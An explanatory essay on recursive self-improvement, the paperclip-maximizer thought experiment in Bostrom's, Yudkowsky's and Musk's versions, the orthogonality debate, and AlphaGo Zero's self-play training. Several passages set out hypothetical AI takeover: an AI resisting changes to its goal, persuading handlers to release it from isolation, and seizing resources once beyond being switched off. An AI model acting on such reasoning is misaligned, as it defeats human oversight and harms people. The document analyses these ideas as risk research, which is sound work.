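# Recursive self-improvement at a single task, and how much the paperclip scenario depends on it

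## What it means for an AI to improve itself at one task

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system gets better at something, and each gain also makes it better at finding the next one. Self-improvement was among the proposed topics of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. Half a century of attempts then failed, according to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), and the belief that a machine could go on improving itself indefinitely came to be called the "bootstrap fallacy". Interest has since returned. Der Spiegel (2026) counted recursive self-improvement among the ideas that most excite AI experts, but noted that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did not think anyone had achieved it yet.

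The idea also appears in popular retellings of the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a very capable AI with the goal of making paperclips converts the Earth, and then parts of space, to that use. In these retellings, someone tells an AI to make paperclips, the AI rewrites its own program to get better at making them, and the new version rewrites itself again, and so on without limit. The premise is that a system with one task can become arbitrarily good at it just by reprogramming itself enough times.

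### One goal, many skills

"An AI that only makes paperclips" is an ambiguous description. It could describe a factory controller, a program that sets the wire feed, the cutting length and the force of the bend. Such a controller has a narrow capability, meaning skill at one kind of task that does not carry over to others. It might improve for months, until it wastes almost no wire and the machines run as fast as their motors allow. Nothing it learned would help it buy steel, design a second factory or persuade an engineer not to switch it off.

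Unlike an AI that improves only at one task, the AI in the paperclip scenario has general capabilities. It can plan, do science, build machinery and persuade people, and it uses all of these abilities to make paperclips. Only its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is narrow. A narrow goal can still require many skills. For example, a politician who cares only about winning elections has to write speeches, read polls and raise money.

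Retellings in which the AI "gets better and better at its one task" tend to start with the factory controller and end with the planner, a step that needs an argument. A program that became superb at one task would be evidence about narrow capability, but it wouldn't settle whether a system with a single goal could acquire all the other skills the story requires.

### A compiler that compiles itself

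The simplest self-improving program is the optimising compiler, which is harmless and has existed for decades. It translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run, and looks for ways to make those instructions run faster. Because a compiler is itself a program, programmers can write it in the language it translates and then have it compile its own source code. This seems to allow endless improvement, with each version of the compiler producing a faster one.

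*Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one of a series of blog posts by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on self-improving machines, explains why an optimising compiler cannot keep improving itself by compiling its own source code. The compiler can make a program faster, but the same inputs must still give the same outputs. When it compiles its own source code, the result is a faster compiler. That faster compiler applies the same rules to the same source code, so it produces the same instructions as before, and the second pass takes less time but brings no further improvement. In a post from the following week, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky imagines a single boost of something like 50%, after which the compiler never improves again.

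The compiler became faster, but its stock of optimisations stayed the same size, and only a larger stock would have let a later pass find more. Yudkowsky allows for an exception, a compiler that searches so many possible optimisations that it normally runs out of time and has to settle for those it has found. A faster version would get further through the search. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the next pass achieves a fifth more optimisation, for a total of 24%, and the pass after that reaches 24.8%. Each gain helps to produce the next, but each is only a fifth the size of the one before (20 points, then 4, then 0.8), so the total never exceeds 25%.

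Getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two assignments for a sophisticated AI. If asked to write a chess program, the AI uses its existing knowledge and methods, and writing the program doesn't change the AI itself. If asked to devise a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it may find one better than its own. It can then install that algorithm and use its improved memory in whatever it does next, including the search for further improvements. Yudkowsky compares the difference to interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest keeps receiving $10 a year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds receives larger payments over time.

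Most improvements in history have not changed whatever produced them. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) describes how evolution produced enormously complex animals such as cats while mutation and selection hardly changed, and how scientists build on one another's discoveries with much the same brains as the first farmers had. Exceptions such as sexual reproduction, which changed how evolution itself works, are rare enough that biologists divide the history of life by them.

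Computer scientists have since turned the distinction into a classification. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, defines and surveys the different types. The lowest is mere self-modification, as in a polymorphic computer virus that keeps changing its own code but gets no better at anything. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement increases a system's ability to improve itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply this scheme to systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and classify nearly all of them as weak self-improvers. In their view, improvement levels off mainly because the models cannot reliably evaluate changes to themselves. Most systems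 therefore depend on an outside evaluator, the test or score that determines what counts as an improvement.

### The program and the workshop around it

In much of what is now called AI self-improvement, people choose the goals, AI systems write code and run experiments, large computers train a new model, and the new model takes over some of the work on its successor. No program in this process needs to edit its own source code, although the phrase "improves itself" suggests one that does.

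Writers disagree about whether the term "recursive self-improvement" should cover an AI improving itself at one task. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, to include an AI that edits its own files, an AI that builds an entirely new system, cases where people still do almost all the work, and cases where the gains soon die out. Yudkowsky wanted a narrow term. To him, inventing agriculture and using the surplus to feed more inventors seemed a different kind of event from rewriting one's own source code, and he thought that using one name for both would settle by definition whether they behave alike.

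In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, set out to have a team build computer tools that would help it build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. In his debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson concluded from this case that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, so a small group improving its own tools in private will not race ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought the self-improvement loop had been too weak. A mouse helps a little with designing computers, but it can't design a better mouse, so people still had to do most of the work.

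The two explanations are compatible, but the second has a limit. If computers do a tenth of the work of designing computers, even an infinitely fast computer would shorten the job by only a tenth, because the other nine-tenths would take as long as before. A wider process can improve itself, but how much depends on the share of its own work that the improvement affects.

### Why a loop need not explode

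Even a closed loop, in which each gain helps produce the next, can level off. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a line of machines, each designing the next, in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the following generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplied together (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on), these gains approach a total of a little over 21%, however long the process runs. If every round instead brings 10%, ten rounds give about 2.6 times the starting level. If the percentage gain itself rises each round, growth is faster still.

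| Rounds completed | Each gain half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5% …) | Every gain 10% | Gains rising by a point (10%, 11%, 12% …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.61 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 2.59 | 3.86 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 6.73 | 34.5 |

*Performance as a multiple of the starting level*

All of these processes are recursive, and they look identical after one round. They differ in the size of each gain relative to the last. Yudkowsky represents this ratio with *k*, a symbol from nuclear physics for the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is 0.9994 but grows if it is 1.0006.

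Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling. If the gains are 10%, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, the total has no upper limit, but doubling the starting level takes more than six hundred rounds. Growth that slow may be equivalent to a ceiling in practice, but it is a different claim, and early data from a real system will seldom be enough to distinguish the two.

A table of rounds also leaves out the calendar. Ord points out that if a round can never take less than some minimum time, say a month, then performance stays finite at every date, no matter how large the gains become. Growth to infinity by a fixed date requires the rounds themselves to shrink towards nothing. He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of their own computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next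 takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop any real process well before then. (Economists have a more formal condition for runaway growth, which turns on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.)

Whether improvement looks steady or exponential can depend on the unit of measurement. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, as Ord observes. Paperclips per day is a definite quantity, but "10% more intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scale.

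### Good's argument, and which skill it concerns

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual work would also design better machines than any human could. Those machines would design better ones in turn, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

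In Good's argument, the skill that compounds is designing machines. His machine has this skill because he defines it as better than people at everything intellectual; he does not claim that any skill would compound with enough practice. Chalmers calls a capacity self-amplifying if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with that capacity. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. He thinks most of the abilities people care about are not self-amplifying, and will grow explosively only to the extent that they are correlated with one that is. Bending wire is plainly not self-amplifying, since a machine that bends wire twice as well is no better at designing wire-bending machines. Runaway improvement in paperclip-making would therefore depend on runaway improvement in design.

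The central question is whether design ability compounds, and Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most promising objection. Yudkowsky replies that he sees no sign of diminishing returns in the evolution of brains, at least up to the human level. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, did not need exponentially more time for each step towards them. This argument has some weight for general intelligence but much less for a single task, because a task can have a limit that greater intelligence cannot raise. For example, a paperclip needs a certain length of wire, and even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against another perfect player.

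### Questions for each case

Whether a real system bears out the premise depends on the answers to five questions.

- What improved? It may have been speed, a score on a test, the quality of a product or the range of things the system can do. The compiler gained speed alone.
- What did the improving? The improver might be a learning algorithm, the program itself, a team of researchers, an AI, or some mixture, and in a mixture it matters who did the larger share.
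- Did the improver itself improve? If a fixed procedure turns out better and better products, progress can be fast and still not be recursive.
- Where was the ceiling? Logic or physics may set it, and so may the evaluator, since a system cannot make measured progress beyond a perfect score.
- Did the skill spread to other tasks? An AI that converts the Earth into paperclips needs a great many skills besides making paperclips, and improvement that stays inside one task will not supply them.

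## The paperclip scenario in its authors' own words

The first published version of the scenario is shorter and plainer than its retellings. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom asked what would follow if people built a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, from science to dealing with others. Two brief passages mention paperclips, as an example of how odd its goal might be. The scenario isn't set in a factory, and nobody tells the AI to make paperclips.

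### A superintelligence with an arbitrary goal

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes any system that is good at only one thing. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that it was smart only at chess, and even there was not vastly better than the best people. He considered "domain-specific" superintelligences worth exploring but set them aside. He thought it might be feasible to build a specialised system that could think only about a limited set of problems. A general one, in his view, would make its own plans and act on its own initiative, so people should think of it more as an agent than as a tool.

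The paper then lists eight ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. The third is self-improvement. Bostrom expected one superintelligence to lead to a more advanced one, partly because it could build better hardware and partly by improving its own source code. Paperclips first appear in the seventh item, which concerns motives. A superintelligence might have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal.

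The list also includes speed. Bostrom thought it seemed much easier to get from human-level AI to superintelligence than to reach human level, so the last stage might take days rather than years. Self-improvement could explain such a jump, but he does not say that it must be the cause.

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom describes a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system. The superintelligence then turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The abilities that let it do this have little to do with paperclips. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing, weapons that could disarm a nuclear state, and space probes that copy themselves. He thought it might be able to defeat any opposition, and that it might talk its handlers into releasing it even if it were on an isolated computer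 with only a text connection.

### The factory and the million paperclips

Bostrom added the factory in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI designed to manage production in a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and then ever larger parts of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns much of the reachable universe into equipment that serves its goal. His other example is an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that remained open until November 2026. All the damage would come from the hardware, since the answer itself would be harmless.

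Bostrom argues that an AI might never stop making paperclips even if its goal were limited to making at least one million, because an agent that reasons well about evidence will never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, some of the clips may be faulty, or its memory of making them may be false.

Suppose the AI puts its chance of failure at one in a billion, and making another batch of clips would cut it to one in two billion. Even this tiny improvement favors continuing, because the goal gives no weight to wire, energy or human objections. If success is worth 1 and the chance of failure is *p*, stopping now is worth 1 − *p*. Continuing is worth more if it lowers *p* at all, so the AI reaches the same conclusion after every batch.

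Wording the goal more carefully doesn't easily solve the problem. An AI told to make exactly one million clips would not make extra ones, but it could keep recounting and inspecting them, and build more computers to check its own reasoning for mistakes. It could do the same if the target were a range of 999,000 to 1,001,000. Bostrom also considers an AI that stops searching once it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. This AI doesn't need to push the chance any higher, but the first plan it finds might be the one that maximises the chance of success, which also meets the 95% threshold and uses just as many resources.

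The argument depends on conditions that Bostrom mostly states. The goal must contain no penalty for large side effects, and the AI must have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to overcome all resistance. An AI that people could still switch off would do better to recount its paperclips quietly than to seize a steelworks, because if the attempt failed, people would stop it from counting.

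A deadline also helps. If the goal is to have a million clips by midnight, nothing the AI does after midnight can affect whether it succeeded. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to satisfy would give an AI less reason to build infrastructure or improve its own intelligence. Bostrom claimed only that it is much easier to believe you have solved the problem than to solve it, not that it has no solution.

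The factory AI never improves itself in these pages. Bostrom starts with a superintelligence that already has its lead. Elsewhere in the chapter he mentions a "seed AI", an early system meant to extend its own abilities, and counts a seed AI that never reaches superintelligence among the harmless failures. So self-improvement could have produced the superintelligence the story starts with.

Bostrom also doesn't treat specialised knowledge as a safeguard. He warns that a superintelligence with data only about petroleum engineering could still infer a great deal about human science, instruments and society. His warning concerns a general reasoner that people have confined to one subject, and it gives no reason to expect a program that is good only at petroleum engineering to become a general reasoner through practice.

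Bostrom later gave a version closer to the popular one, in an interview with Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). In this "cartoon example", the AI running the factory is dumb at first. As it gets smarter it runs the factory better, and the pleased owner wants more progress. Once it is smart enough, it realises that there are other ways to get more paperclips, which might involve taking control away from people. Bostrom does not say what makes the AI smarter, though the owner's wish for progress suggests that people are at least partly responsible for improving it.

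In the same interview, Ford described superintelligence as the result of an AI improving itself in a loop. Bostrom called that "one scenario" and said the transition could happen in other ways. Ford then asked whether the dangers all depended on reaching general AI and superintelligence, with narrow AI posing risks that were significant but not existential, meaning they did not threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Bostrom agreed.

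Retellings often merge these versions. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of the 2025 book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes an AI tasked with raising a paperclip factory's output. According to the chapter, if the AI can improve itself in service of that goal, the result is the outcome in Bostrom's 2003 sentence about transforming the Earth. But in Bostrom's paper, that outcome follows from a mistake in the goal system, and there is no factory.

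### Yudkowsky's version

It is unclear who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips in March 2003 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, and Bostrom's paper dates from the same year. Editors of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* page credited first Bostrom, then both men, then Yudkowsky alone.

Yudkowsky also says that most people have misunderstood the point. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki entry on an online forum he founded, many readers took the lesson to be that people might give an AI the wrong goal. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment. Yudkowsky has said that he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which the AI ends up with a different goal from the one people intended. *What’s wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a 2023 post on the forum,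 explains that in his version the builders wanted something useful and the AI happened to acquire the goal of making paperclips. The builders would not have written that goal themselves, so they could not make it safe by adding a limit of one million paperclips.

This is why the wiki now refers to "squiggles", tiny molecular shapes of no value to anyone. A comment on *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in Arbital, another wiki on AI risk, similarly says that people who predict an AI will become a paperclip maximiser mean that it will pursue some goal, not necessarily paperclips, that is far enough from human preferences for the result to be just as worthless.

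Arbital also defines the value of a possible future as the number of paperclips in it multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The billionth clip therefore counts for as much as the first, so no number of paperclips is enough for the AI.

Self-improvement has a much larger role in the LessWrong entry than in either of Bostrom's written versions. The entry describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI). In an earlier wording, preserved by the Alignment Forum, the AGI starts at roughly human level and might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or begin to manufacture them. The entry says that, "most importantly", it would then undergo an intelligence explosion, improving its own intelligence in order to get more paperclips and using each gain to improve further.

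According to a later passage in the same entry, the catastrophe could also happen without an intelligence explosion. If AI systems already ran most of society, the first borderline AGI might take over the rest with some relatively narrow trick. In that case, much of the necessary power would come from the automation people had already put in place.

### Musk's strawberry picker

The version closest to the popular premise is Elon Musk's, which is about strawberries. It goes back to a Vanity Fair interview, *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (Dowd, 2017). *Strawberry Fields Forever* (Loukides, 2023) quotes a later retelling by the financial columnist Matt Levine. Someone gives an AI the task of picking strawberries. As it redesigns itself to be more effective, it might decide that the best way to maximise its output is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth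 with strawberry fields.

Self-redesign seems to take the AI in Musk's example from a harmless job to ending civilisation, but in his example Musk does not explain how an AI redesigning itself to pick strawberries would acquire the knowledge or the means to do this. A better strawberry picker finds more of the ripe fruit, bruises less of it and moves faster along the rows. Once it has picked every ripe berry in the field, it can pick no more until someone plants another field. To decide that civilisation is in the way, it would have to know about land, governments and weapons, and it would then need the means to destroy civilisation.

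| Version | Goal | Breadth of ability | Self-improvement | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | As many paperclips as possible, through a design mistake | General, far above human | A separate consequence of superintelligence | Human level to superintelligence perhaps within days |
| Bostrom, 2014 | As many as possible; also at least, or exactly, one million | General, far above human | Not described in the factory example | Not given; the AI already has its lead |
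| Bostrom to Ford, 2018 | As many as possible | Low at first, later enough to take control | The AI gets smarter; the cause is left open | Gradual, then a rush beyond human control |
| LessWrong | As many clips or squiggles as possible; in Yudkowsky's account, nobody intended it | General | Central, though the entry allows a version without it | An explosion, with no dates |
| Musk's example, as Loukides quotes it | As many strawberries as possible | One task at the start | The AI redesigns itself, and this leads to the catastrophe | Not given |

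*What each version of the scenario assumes*

### The argument in seven premises

Behind these versions is an argument with seven premises.

1. The AI has general capability.
2. Its final goal has no safe stopping point.
3. Its ability is very high from the start, or self-improvement raises it that far.
4. Its gains reach planning, persuasion and technology, and not only the making of paperclips.
5. It gains a lead over everyone who could stop it.
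6. Its goal survives any rewriting of its program.
7. Nothing in the goal protects people.

If all seven hold, the AI has a reason to take the Earth's materials, the ability to take them, and no reason to spare anyone who depends on them. Bostrom's 2003 paper contains all seven in some form, though not as a list. Musk's example includes a goal and a machine that redesigns itself, but the listener has to fill in most of the rest.

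In premise 3, self-improvement is one of two ways to reach a very high level of ability. (The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the economist Joshua Gans disagree on the separate question of whether a paperclip AI would choose to improve itself.) Premise 4 adds almost nothing if the AI starts out as a superintelligence, because its abilities are already broad. But the scenario depends almost entirely on premise 4 if the AI starts as a factory controller, because skill at bending wire does not carry over to markets, people or weapons.

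Premise 5 requires the AI to have a lead over other AIs, which depends on their abilities as well as its own. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a world in which several AIs have comparable power and one of them wants paperclips. He compares that AI to a billionaire's foundation whose mission came from a random word generator, which would be a wasted opportunity but no threat to the species. The lead also depends on speed. An AI that went from human level to superintelligence in days might leave its rivals no time to catch up, whereas one that took decades would probably have rivals of comparable power.

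Self-improvement can also work against the scenario, because every rewrite is a chance for the goal to change. Bostrom supports premise 6 by arguing that an AI judges any change by its current goal. A paperclip AI would make fewer paperclips if its goal changed, so it has a reason to refuse the change. But he told Ford that an AI at roughly human level, or one in a hurry, might accidentally damage its goal while trying to become a better thinker. The many early rewrites in the popular story would happen while the AI was near human level, when this risk is present. After an accidental change, the outcome might no longer involve paperclips, but the AI wouldn't be safe, since it could be just as indifferent to people while pursuing its new goal.

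Premise 7 looks the easiest to remove. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes the goal "make ten paperclips and then do nothing", with the condition that the AI must not kill anyone or otherwise disturb the world. The commenter argues that if the builders can specify ten paperclips, they should be able to specify that condition too. But "paperclip" is far easier to define than "disturb", because every action disturbs something and the builders would have to decide which disturbances count. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might understand what its builders meant and still act only on the goal they gave it.

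### What more skill at the task could achieve

Suppose a factory receives 1,000 tonnes of wire a year and each paperclip takes one gram. If the factory wastes 10% of its wire, it makes 900 million clips. With no waste, it would make a billion, an increase of about 11%. Faster machines would use up the year's wire sooner but would not make more clips from it.

If a factory wastes a fraction *s* of its wire, eliminating that waste multiplies its output by 1/(1 − *s*), so a factory that already wastes less has less to gain.

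| Wire wasted now | Largest possible gain from perfect efficiency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1% | 1% |

*How much more a factory could make from the same wire*

A designer might save some wire by making the clip thinner, but the clip still has to hold paper, so that saving has a limit too. Past that limit, making more paperclips takes more wire. The perfectly efficient factory would need 1,800 tonnes of wire a year to double its original output.

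Converting the Earth into paperclips would be a far larger increase. The planet contains very roughly 2 × 10²⁷ grams of iron, enough for about two billion billion times the perfect factory's yearly output. Perfect efficiency raised output by a factor of 1.11. The rest of the increase would come from obtaining material, which means buying or seizing mines, building machines to dig, and overcoming the people who object.

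The harm comes from the AI's ability to acquire resources and defeat opposition, together with a goal that gives it a reason to do so. An AI that bent wire perfectly but had a fixed supply would stop when the wire ran out, while one that wasted half its wire but could take control of the world's steel would be extremely dangerous.

The LessWrong entry is consistent with this, even though it defines intelligence as the power to maximise a goal, in this case the number of paperclips. On that definition, getting better at the task is the same as becoming more intelligent, but the task includes every possible route to more paperclips, from chemistry to politics to space travel. An AI that kept improving at all of those would be dangerous, and it would have general capability.

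### Does the argument use two kinds of intelligence?

Some philosophers doubt that even an AI with general capability could be both clever enough to take over the Earth and intent on making paperclips. Such an AI, they suggest, should also be clever enough to see that paperclips are not worth it. The standard answer is the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012) stated it, with some caveats, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one axis does not determine its position on a perpendicular axis.

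Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that this answer changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. They reduce the case for AI as an existential risk to two claims. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both claims are true if read charitably. But the first is about general intelligence, which is the kind humans have, only more of it, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. An argument that switches between the two meanings is invalid, so they try to repair it by using one meaning throughout.

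If both claims concern general intelligence, the AI should be able to do what people do, including think about its goals and sometimes change them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could decide that this is a poor way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon ask why a mind that surpasses people in nearly every respect could not do the same.

If both claims concern instrumental intelligence, it is hard to explain how the AI becomes dangerous at all. AlphaGo and AlphaZero play board games far better than any person, so they already have superhuman instrumental ability, yet they threaten nobody. A chess program represents nothing beyond the 64 squares of the board. To become a threat, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and work out, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off.

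Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, and compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps reconsidering which problem matters and may give up a battle to win the war. They doubt that an AI could widen its frame enough to think of robbing a bank to bribe its Go opponent without also being able to ask whether winning is worth anyone's life. Any line between the two kinds of thought seems arbitrary to them.

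Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. A paperclip AI can fully consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard of "better" is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal.

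The same reasoning applies to moral statements. Häggström grants that a superintelligent Go player could consider the statement that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the statement is false for that player, and a more intelligent player is less likely to accept a false statement. If "bad" means "increases suffering", the player can agree with the statement and still have no reason to care.

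Häggström identifies two exceptions to premise 6. In one, a stronger AI threatens the paperclip AI. Suppose the stronger AI can read the paperclip AI's program. It offers a permanent, mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip AI adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip within reach if it refuses. The paperclip AI would give up its goal because doing so would get it more paperclips. Premise 6 therefore holds in most situations but not all.

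The other exception is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Most of Häggström's reply would fail if moral realism were true, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover those truths, and knowing them would make it act on them. He admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that stable goals of the paperclip kind are possible. He is sceptical that all three conditions hold, but he gives this some probability and concludes that it lowers the risk without removing it. Even if they do hold, people might not be safe, since an objective morality could favour a world without them.

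Häggström has the stronger argument about goals. Being able to question a goal doesn't give an AI a reason to abandon it, and Müller and Cannon do not show where an AI with only one standard of value would get a second one. But his reply describes an ideal agent that judges everything by a single fixed standard, and the AIs people build may not work that way. The orthogonality thesis is limited in a similar way, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible and does not establish which are likely.

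Häggström's example leaves open the question about chess and Go programs, because his Go player is a superintelligence from the start and can think about banks, bribes and off switches. A program that can represent only the board cannot use any of these to win, however much it improves at the game.

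## Go programs that learned by playing themselves

The clearest real case of a program raising itself far above human level at one task is in the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround the most territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had started by imitating the moves of human experts. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random moves, and learned by playing itself. Within three days it was strong enough to win all 100 games of a match against the version that had beaten Lee.

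### How each player trains the next

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how AlphaGo Zero did this. The program is built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network takes in a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The numbers are random at first, so the output is useless. Training then repeats four steps.

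1. The network proposes moves for the current position.
2. A search looks ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations, each following one line of play to a position it has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. The search favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried. It ends with its own probability for each move, based on how often it chose that move.
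3. The program picks a move using the search's probabilities, and continues in this way for both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.

The adjusted network then goes back to the first step. Suppose it gives an opening move a probability of 10%, but the positions after that move keep looking good, so the search follows it in 800 of the 1,600 simulations. The search therefore gives the move 50%, and training raises the network's 10% towards that figure. The network will then give the move a higher probability from the start, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

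For each position, training reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's prediction. If the player wins, a prediction of 0.2 makes the first term 0.64, while a prediction of 0.8 makes it 0.04. In the second term, *π* is the search's probabilities and *p* is the network's, and the term is smallest when the two match. The last term is a small penalty on the size of the network's numbers *θ*, which helps keep the network from memorising particular games.

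DeepMind also tested each new version of the network before using it to generate training games. The new version played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best version generated 25,000 games in each round.

### Three days, then forty

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program was capturing stones greedily, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours it was playing for influence and territory. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. In their hundred-game match, AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's AI chips and the older version used 48.

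DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for forty days, on 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Master was rated 4,858, and the version that beat Lee was rated 3,739.

Learning without human teaching seems to have helped. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted the moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Once a program matches the experts it imitates, it has little more to learn from them, but it can still learn by playing itself because its opponent is always as strong as it is.

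Much of the final strength came from the search procedure, which people wrote. The network trained for forty days scored 3,055 when it played whichever move it rated highest without looking ahead. Adding the search raised the score by more than 2,000 points.

### The same method in chess and shogi

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports that training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 of Google's chips generating the games. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reports 44 million games for chess and 24 million for shogi.

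AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match between them, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of its three games: chess, shogi and Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi or chess cannot play Go well. The learning method was general across board games, but people still had to supply the rules of each new game and a way to represent its board and moves.

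### What improved and what stayed fixed

During a run, the rules, the network design, the search procedure, the training formula and the hardware stayed the same. Only the numbers inside the network changed. The learning algorithm that changed them did not improve between the first day and the fortieth.

One part of the process, the games, did improve. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that each round made the program slightly stronger, which also improved the next round's games. Each gain thus fed into later training, but the better games did not make learning accelerate. The three-day run gained thousands of Elo points in its first 36 hours, by which time it had passed AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739. The longer run used a larger network, yet after forty days it ended only about 1,450 points above AlphaGo Lee.

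People improved the learning method between programs. DeepMind's researchers replaced the network design used against Lee with a newer one, which added over 600 Elo points, and combined two separate networks into one, which added around 600 more. They also retuned the search settings between the three-day and forty-day runs. The developer of KataGo, a later open-source Go program, made further changes that reduced the computation needed for training by several orders of magnitude compared with ELF OpenGo, an earlier program of the same kind.

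AlphaGo Zero could not have made any of these changes, because all it could do was place a stone or pass. (Some other programs, from EURISKO to the Darwin Gödel Machine, have been able to alter part of their own improver.)

### How much strength computing power buys

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the returns to training in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex suited the experiment because its difficulty depends on board size and an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play one another.

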